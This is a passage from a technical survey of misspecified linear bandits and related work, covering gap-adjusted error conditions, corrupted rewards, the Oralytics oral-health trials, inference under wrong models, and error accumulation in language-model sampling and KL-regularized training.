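In each round of a second experiment, the learner saw one photograph of a cat and one of a dog and had to pick the cat, using 512 features from a neural network. Here Δ is 1, so the worst-case threshold Δ/√d is about 0.04. SupLinUCB's regret levelled off when ε was 0.1 or less, so the threshold was somewhat pessimistic. However, the experiment reached ε = 0.1 only by discarding every picture that the linear model fitted less well, about three quarters of them.

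### Errors that grow with how bad an action is

A model used only to find the best action does not need to be accurate about bad ones. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, formalize this idea for a fixed set of actions by requiring the model's error on each action to be at most ρ times that action's regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best, for some ρ below 1. The model must therefore be exact for the best action but may be far off for poor ones.

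Suppose the model puts an action g below the best. The true shortfall r differs from g by at most ρr, so r ≤ g + ρr, and therefore

r ≤ g/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, an action is at most 25% worse than the model implies. Using this argument, Liu, Yin and Wang showed that ordinary LinUCB has regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimension. The algorithm doesn't require ρ as an input.

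Their theorem requires ρ to be below about 1/(8d√(log T)), which is stricter than the 1/√(log T) in their introduction. With ten features, a million rounds and the remaining constants set to one, the model's error on each action can be at most 0.4% of that action's regret. They conjectured that a better algorithm could handle any ρ below 1.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) disproved the conjecture in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* with a version of the needle problem. The earlier example meets the condition with ρ = 0.2, because the model is exact for the good action and off by at most 0.01 for the others, whose regret is 0.05. The learner still has to find the good action by trial. In general, no algorithm can tolerate a ρ much above 1/√d. They also gave an algorithm that reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

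*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reaches the same order of regret with the phased elimination method of Lattimore and colleagues, changing only a constant. It requires ρ ≤ 1/(16√d), which is about 2% for ten features and no longer shrinks as T grows. The user again does not supply ρ.

### Large errors that leave the ranking intact

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) places no limit on the size of the error. In its example, two actions have rewards of 20 and 18. Each has a single feature, with values 3 and 1, so a linear model predicts 3θ and θ. The largest error is minimized at θ = 9.5, where it is 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the rewards. But without noise, the least-squares estimate of θ is a weighted average of 20/3 and 18 for any mix of data. The estimate is therefore always positive, so the model correctly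 ranks the first action higher.

If we swap the rewards, the estimate is still positive and the model still ranks the first action highest, even though that action is now the wrong one. The error is 10.5, not much larger than before, so the size of the error is a poor predictor of whether the learner will succeed.

Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the best action first for every possible mix of data. To check this, it is enough to take each set of d actions with linearly independent features, fit their d rewards exactly, and see whether the resulting model ranks the best action first. On robust problems, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, as does ε-greedy, which explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise picks the action with the highest prediction. A similar condition covers contextual problems.

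The needle problem is not robust, because a model fit to d of the unrewarded actions predicts zero for every action. Similarly, FALCON+ failed on the step-shaped reward because the model ranked the actions correctly for some mixes of data but not for others. The robustness condition may explain why simple algorithms often do well with poor models, but users cannot check it in advance because it depends on the true rewards.

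### Models with few relevant features

*Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) restricts the model instead of its errors, by assuming that only s of the d coefficients are nonzero. It also assumes that rewards have no noise. The learner lists the possible sets of s features, each with a fine grid of coefficients. It then repeatedly tries an action for which two candidates predict clearly different rewards, and discards a candidate that the reward contradicts. When no such action remains, any surviving candidate predicts every reward to within 4ε, without the factor √d.

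The number of tries is at most of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. This is polynomial in d when s is fixed, but it can still be large. With 100 features, of which two matter, and ε = 0.01, there are 4,950 pairs of features and about 160,000 grid points for each pair, which gives about 800 million candidates. If there are only a million actions, trying every action takes fewer tries.

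The result is consistent with the lower bound because the random feature vectors used in that bound make nearly all the coefficients nonzero. Dong and Yang built a sparse version of the needle problem to show that accuracy of order ε still requires a number of tries exponential in s. Sparsity therefore replaces the exponential dependence on d with one on s.

### Reinforcement learning and corrupted rewards

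Vial and colleagues developed their account of SupLinUCB in order to extend it to reinforcement learning. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which both the mean rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are linear in d features, and they allow each to be off by ε. Over N episodes of H steps, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(d³H⁴N) + √d·H²·εN,

up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods had to know ε and had a factor of d instead of √d in the second term. With ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.001, the second term is about 0.32 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10. At ε = 0.01 it is 3.2, so long tasks need much more accurate models than single decisions do.

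The algorithm does not take ε as an input, but the user can set a tolerance at which it stops refining its estimates. Its memory and computing time per episode then stay bounded regardless of the number of episodes. If the tolerance is larger than ε, the tolerance replaces ε in the regret bound.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues extended the condition on ρ to the same setting. It requires the expected total model error encountered under each policy to be at most ρ times that policy's shortfall from the best policy. This allows the model to be badly wrong about situations that good policies avoid. If ρ is below about 1/(dH), the regret grows only as √N.

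The same paper improves on the 2020 guarantee for corrupted rewards when the set of actions is fixed. Let C be the sum over rounds of the largest corruption of any action's reward. The regret is of order d√T + √d·C, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. If 100 of a million rounds are fully corrupted, the corruption term is 100, compared with 10,000 in the 2020 bound, ignoring the dimension in both. The learner has to randomize to achieve this, because an adversary that can predict its actions can force regret of order dC.

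Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtain the same rate for adversarial linear bandits, in which the true coefficients may change in every round. Their algorithm uses a log-determinant barrier, like the 2020 method, and adds a bonus that offsets the bias from corruption. It may be slow to run, and a faster version has a somewhat worse bound.

Both results assume that the user knows C or an upper bound on it, which the 2020 algorithm does not require. The best rate for contextual problems is unknown. When an adversary chooses new actions in every round, the best upper bound cited there has a term of order dC, while the lower bound has one of order √d·C.

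## Why model error matters in deployed learning systems

People who deploy contextual bandits often know that their model is wrong. One example is Oralytics, a series of clinical trials on oral health. Participants receive electric toothbrushes with sensors, and a contextual bandit algorithm decides when their phones show messages that encourage brushing. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023 and a main trial that began that fall, with 70 participants for 70 days each. At two decisions a day, the main trial involves 140 decisions per participant, or 9,800 in total. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm as a generalization of Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best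 one given the data so far.

The models in such trials are small. In simulations of a later Oralytics trial, *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) gave the algorithms five features, including a constant and the time of day. Five numbers cannot fully describe how a person responds to a prompt, but a richer model may do worse in a short trial. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the learning term d√T over 140 decisions is about 59 for five features, and a model error of 0.1 adds about 31. With 20 features and no model error, the learning term alone is about 237, although the learner can lose at most 140.

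Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, describe this as a deliberate choice by practitioners to accept some bias in return for more stable estimates. Other errors are harder to avoid. In one study of medication adherence, scientists wanted to know the effect of patients' negative mood but could measure mood only through a short survey. Adherence might not depend linearly on the survey score, even if it depends linearly on mood itself.

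### When the policy depends on luck

Scientists also want to draw conclusions from a trial's data after it ends. Guo and Xu give an example of how a wrong model can interfere with this. The context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability, but the mean reward is always 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the second. The learner models each action's reward as θx, with no constant term. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, keeping every action's probability at 1% or more. The runs ended in two distinct groups, with different coefficients and different choices in the same context.

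We can see why by working out what the learner would fit in a long run. Suppose it has come to pick the first action 99% of the time when x = 1, and the second 99% of the time when x = −4. Least squares then gives the first action the coefficient

θ = ½·(0.99·1 − 0.01·4)/(0.99·1 + 0.01·16) ≈ 0.41,

and a similar calculation gives −0.02 for the second. At x = 1 the predictions are 0.41 and −0.02, and at x = −4 they are −1.65 and 0.08, so the learner continues as before. If it starts with the opposite pattern, the coefficients are −0.12 and 0.07, and these preserve that pattern too. Chance in the early rounds decides between them.

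As in the FALCON+ simulation, the learner's choices affect the data used to fit its next model. The example is artificial because adding a constant term would make the model exact, and the Oralytics features include one. But Guo and Xu also constructed problems with noisy contexts in which the coefficients under common algorithms such as LinUCB oscillate or approach several different limits.

Suppose an analyst wants the coefficient that best fits the first action's reward over all contexts, which is −0.09. LinUCB's estimate is 0.41 or −0.12, depending on the run. Guo and Xu correct this with importance weights based on the learner's probability of choosing each action. In long runs, the weighted estimate approaches −0.09 under either pattern, but reward noise contributes about 14 times as much to the weighted estimate's variance under one pattern as under the other. Across runs, the estimates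 therefore follow a mixture of narrow and wide distributions, and the standard confidence intervals are unreliable because they assume a single normal distribution.

The weighting therefore works only if the learner's probabilities approach the same limit in every run. Guo and Xu prove that this happens when the statistics behind the learner's choices converge and, near that limit, small changes in those statistics change the probabilities only slightly. Their confidence intervals also require contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a record of the probabilities used, and a minimum probability for every action.

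Several kinds of algorithm have stable probabilities even when the model is wrong. A bandit algorithm that ignores the context does if one action is strictly best on average. Boltzmann exploration, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(prediction/γ), does if the temperature γ is high enough. The proof for the usual least-squares fit requires a very high temperature. With two actions, a single feature that is always 1 or −1, rewards of up to 1 and a minimum probability of 5%, γ must be at least 38,400, which makes the learner choose practically at random. Such a high temperature is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the simulations are more informative about ordinary use.

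Guo and Xu simulated five problems with four algorithms, 2,500 times each. The intervals usually covered the true value about as often as they should, although in the two problems with nonlinear rewards some of the 95% intervals covered it only about 90% of the time. Raising the minimum probability of choosing each action improved coverage substantially, but a 5% minimum makes the learner pick the worse of two actions at least 5% of the time, however much it has learned. In the Oralytics simulations in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Boltzmann sampling also worked better for obtaining consistent conclusions from repeated trials.

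Guo and Xu cite the 2020 paper among methods for choosing actions under a wrong model, and they present inference as a different problem. Their example supports this distinction because both patterns in it lose the same amount, 5/12 in half of the rounds, so an analyst cannot tell from regret alone which pattern produced the data.

### What a regret guarantee gives an operator

The 2020 guarantee limits the average loss of such a system without requiring its operator to estimate ε. With five features and ε = 0.05, model error adds at most about 0.11 to the loss per decision, ignoring constant factors.

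Running the algorithm does not reveal the misspecification level ε. The master algorithm selects copies by their losses, and a copy with a poor guess of ε can still perform well on an easy problem. The operator also cannot measure regret directly, because that would require knowing the loss of the best action in every round. A sample of randomly chosen actions can help estimate the model's error, but it can easily miss an error confined to one action in a million.

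The guarantee also limits only average regret, so particular users can fare much worse. Suppose 1% of decisions concern a group for whom the algorithm always makes the worst choice, with a regret of 1 each time. This adds only 0.01 to the average regret, well within the limit of 0.11. An operator who cares about that group has to measure its outcomes separately.

Finally, regret measures only the outcome the algorithm records. The Oralytics team wants better brushing because it should improve long-term oral health. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* describes the reward as a design choice that the team can change to help the algorithm learn. An algorithm could have low regret on that reward without improving oral health, just as a news site could gain clicks while its readers become less well informed.

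### Small errors in long texts

Dylan Foster's recent work studies model error in language models. Foster is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a Bluesky profile that Flashes, a third-party site, copied in September 2026.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues (2025) study what happens when no model in the class can represent the true distribution of texts. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, ∫(√p − √q)², between the distributions p and q of whole texts. If the best model in the class has error ε², the learned model should have an error of at most C·ε², plus a term that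 vanishes with more data. They ask how C depends on H, the number of tokens in the text.

Standard training maximizes the log-probability of each token in the data. The error bound does not depend on H if the model class contains the true distribution, but otherwise C can be proportional to H. Suppose the best model is accurate except on a fraction ε² of texts, where it gives every token far too little probability. Each of those tokens adds to its training loss, so its average penalty is of order ε²H. Training may then select a model that is slightly wrong everywhere and has a total error of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, the error could rise from 0.0001 to about 0.1, ignoring constants.

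The data contain enough information to avoid this. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C by comparing models on whole texts, but it is too slow for practical use. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can do better than C proportional to H in general. Their example has a best possible error of only 2^(−H), so it does not establish that this limit matters at realistic error levels. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce C to a constant for a simple class of models with fixed features. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide C by any chosen constant, but this requires more computation.

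Like the √d in the bandit bounds, the factor H here multiplies the error of the best available model. The comparison is only an analogy, because Rohatgi and colleagues build on work on imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's behavior, and their learner does not choose which data to collect.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) is about errors in a verifier, a model that scores unfinished answers so that a language model can favor promising ones. The ideal score is the expected value of the finished answer if the language model continues by itself. If the scores have no errors, multiplying each token's probability by the score of the resulting text and then rescaling produces exactly the desired distribution of answers.

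However, small errors in the scores can accumulate. In one example, the tokens a, b and c are equally likely, and the goal is a random string without c. The verifier overrates every string that ends in a by 10%, so the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524 instead of 0.5. After 1,000 tokens, it has produced about 24 too many a's, or 1.5 standard deviations. After 10,000, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, so the strings differ clearly from those it should produce.

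From any unfinished text, the proposed method, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one. It adds a token with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that token times the longer text's score, and deletes one with probability proportional to the current text's score. An inflated score makes VGB both enter and leave a text more often, and the two effects cancel. If the scores of finished answers are exact, VGB's answers approach the right distribution even when the intermediate scores are wrong by a constant factor. VGB may take about H³ steps to produce an answer, or H² with a modification, whereas ordinary sampling takes H.

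The guarantee is weaker if the verifier is accurate only on average. VGB then gives most of the desired answers a reasonable probability, but not necessarily the correct probability. Some weaker conditions, including a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the scores, are not enough for any efficient algorithm.

Rohatgi and colleagues also tested VGB by having a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, write test cases for a Python function. They compared the lengths of the correct answers with the lengths they should have had. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the error was 70 for VGB and 92 for token-by-token sampling. Both methods produced 37% distinct answers. VGB generally needed more computation. The tested version also stopped at the first complete answer, and the theorem does not cover that version. The connection to the 2020 paper is again an analogy, since VGB generalizes a random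 walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for counting and sampling problems.

### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

A direct link to the 2020 paper appears in Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalize changes from an earlier version of the model. In the bandit version of this problem, the learner maximizes

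expected reward − (1/η)·KL(policy, reference policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(η·reward) and rescales. Hong and colleagues explicitly adapt the 2020 paper's treatment of misspecification to this objective, although they use the uniform error, which they call ζ, instead of the average.

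Their regret bound contains the term ηζ²T, in which the model's error ζ is squared. With η = 1, ζ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this term is 100, while ζT alone would be 10,000. The error is squared because the penalized objective is smooth and flat near its maximum, so slightly wrong probabilities reduce it very little. Regret is also measured against a less demanding benchmark, since the best penalized policy still picks inferior actions some of the time. For reinforcement learning with H steps per episode, the term becomes ηH³ζ²T, up to logarithmic factors.

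As printed, the bandit bound seems too strong. If the reference policy picks uniformly among k actions, ordinary regret exceeds the penalized regret by at most T·log(k)/η. Setting η = √(log k)/ζ would then give ordinary regret of order ζT√(log k), plus terms that grow only logarithmically with T for linear models. This bound has no √d factor, and the needle problem rules out such a bound when d is much larger than (log k)² and T is comparable to k. An extra factor of d in the error term would remove the conflict and recover the 2020 rate up to logarithmic factors.

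The method also needs ζ in advance, because it adds ζ to the predicted rewards as a bonus. When ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the method with different guesses, as the 2020 paper does, though they credit their version to a 2024 paper by Li and Yang. Their analysis assumes that the noise in the rewards is rarely extreme, and they note that the penalty may not protect a learner whose reward errors are occasionally very large.
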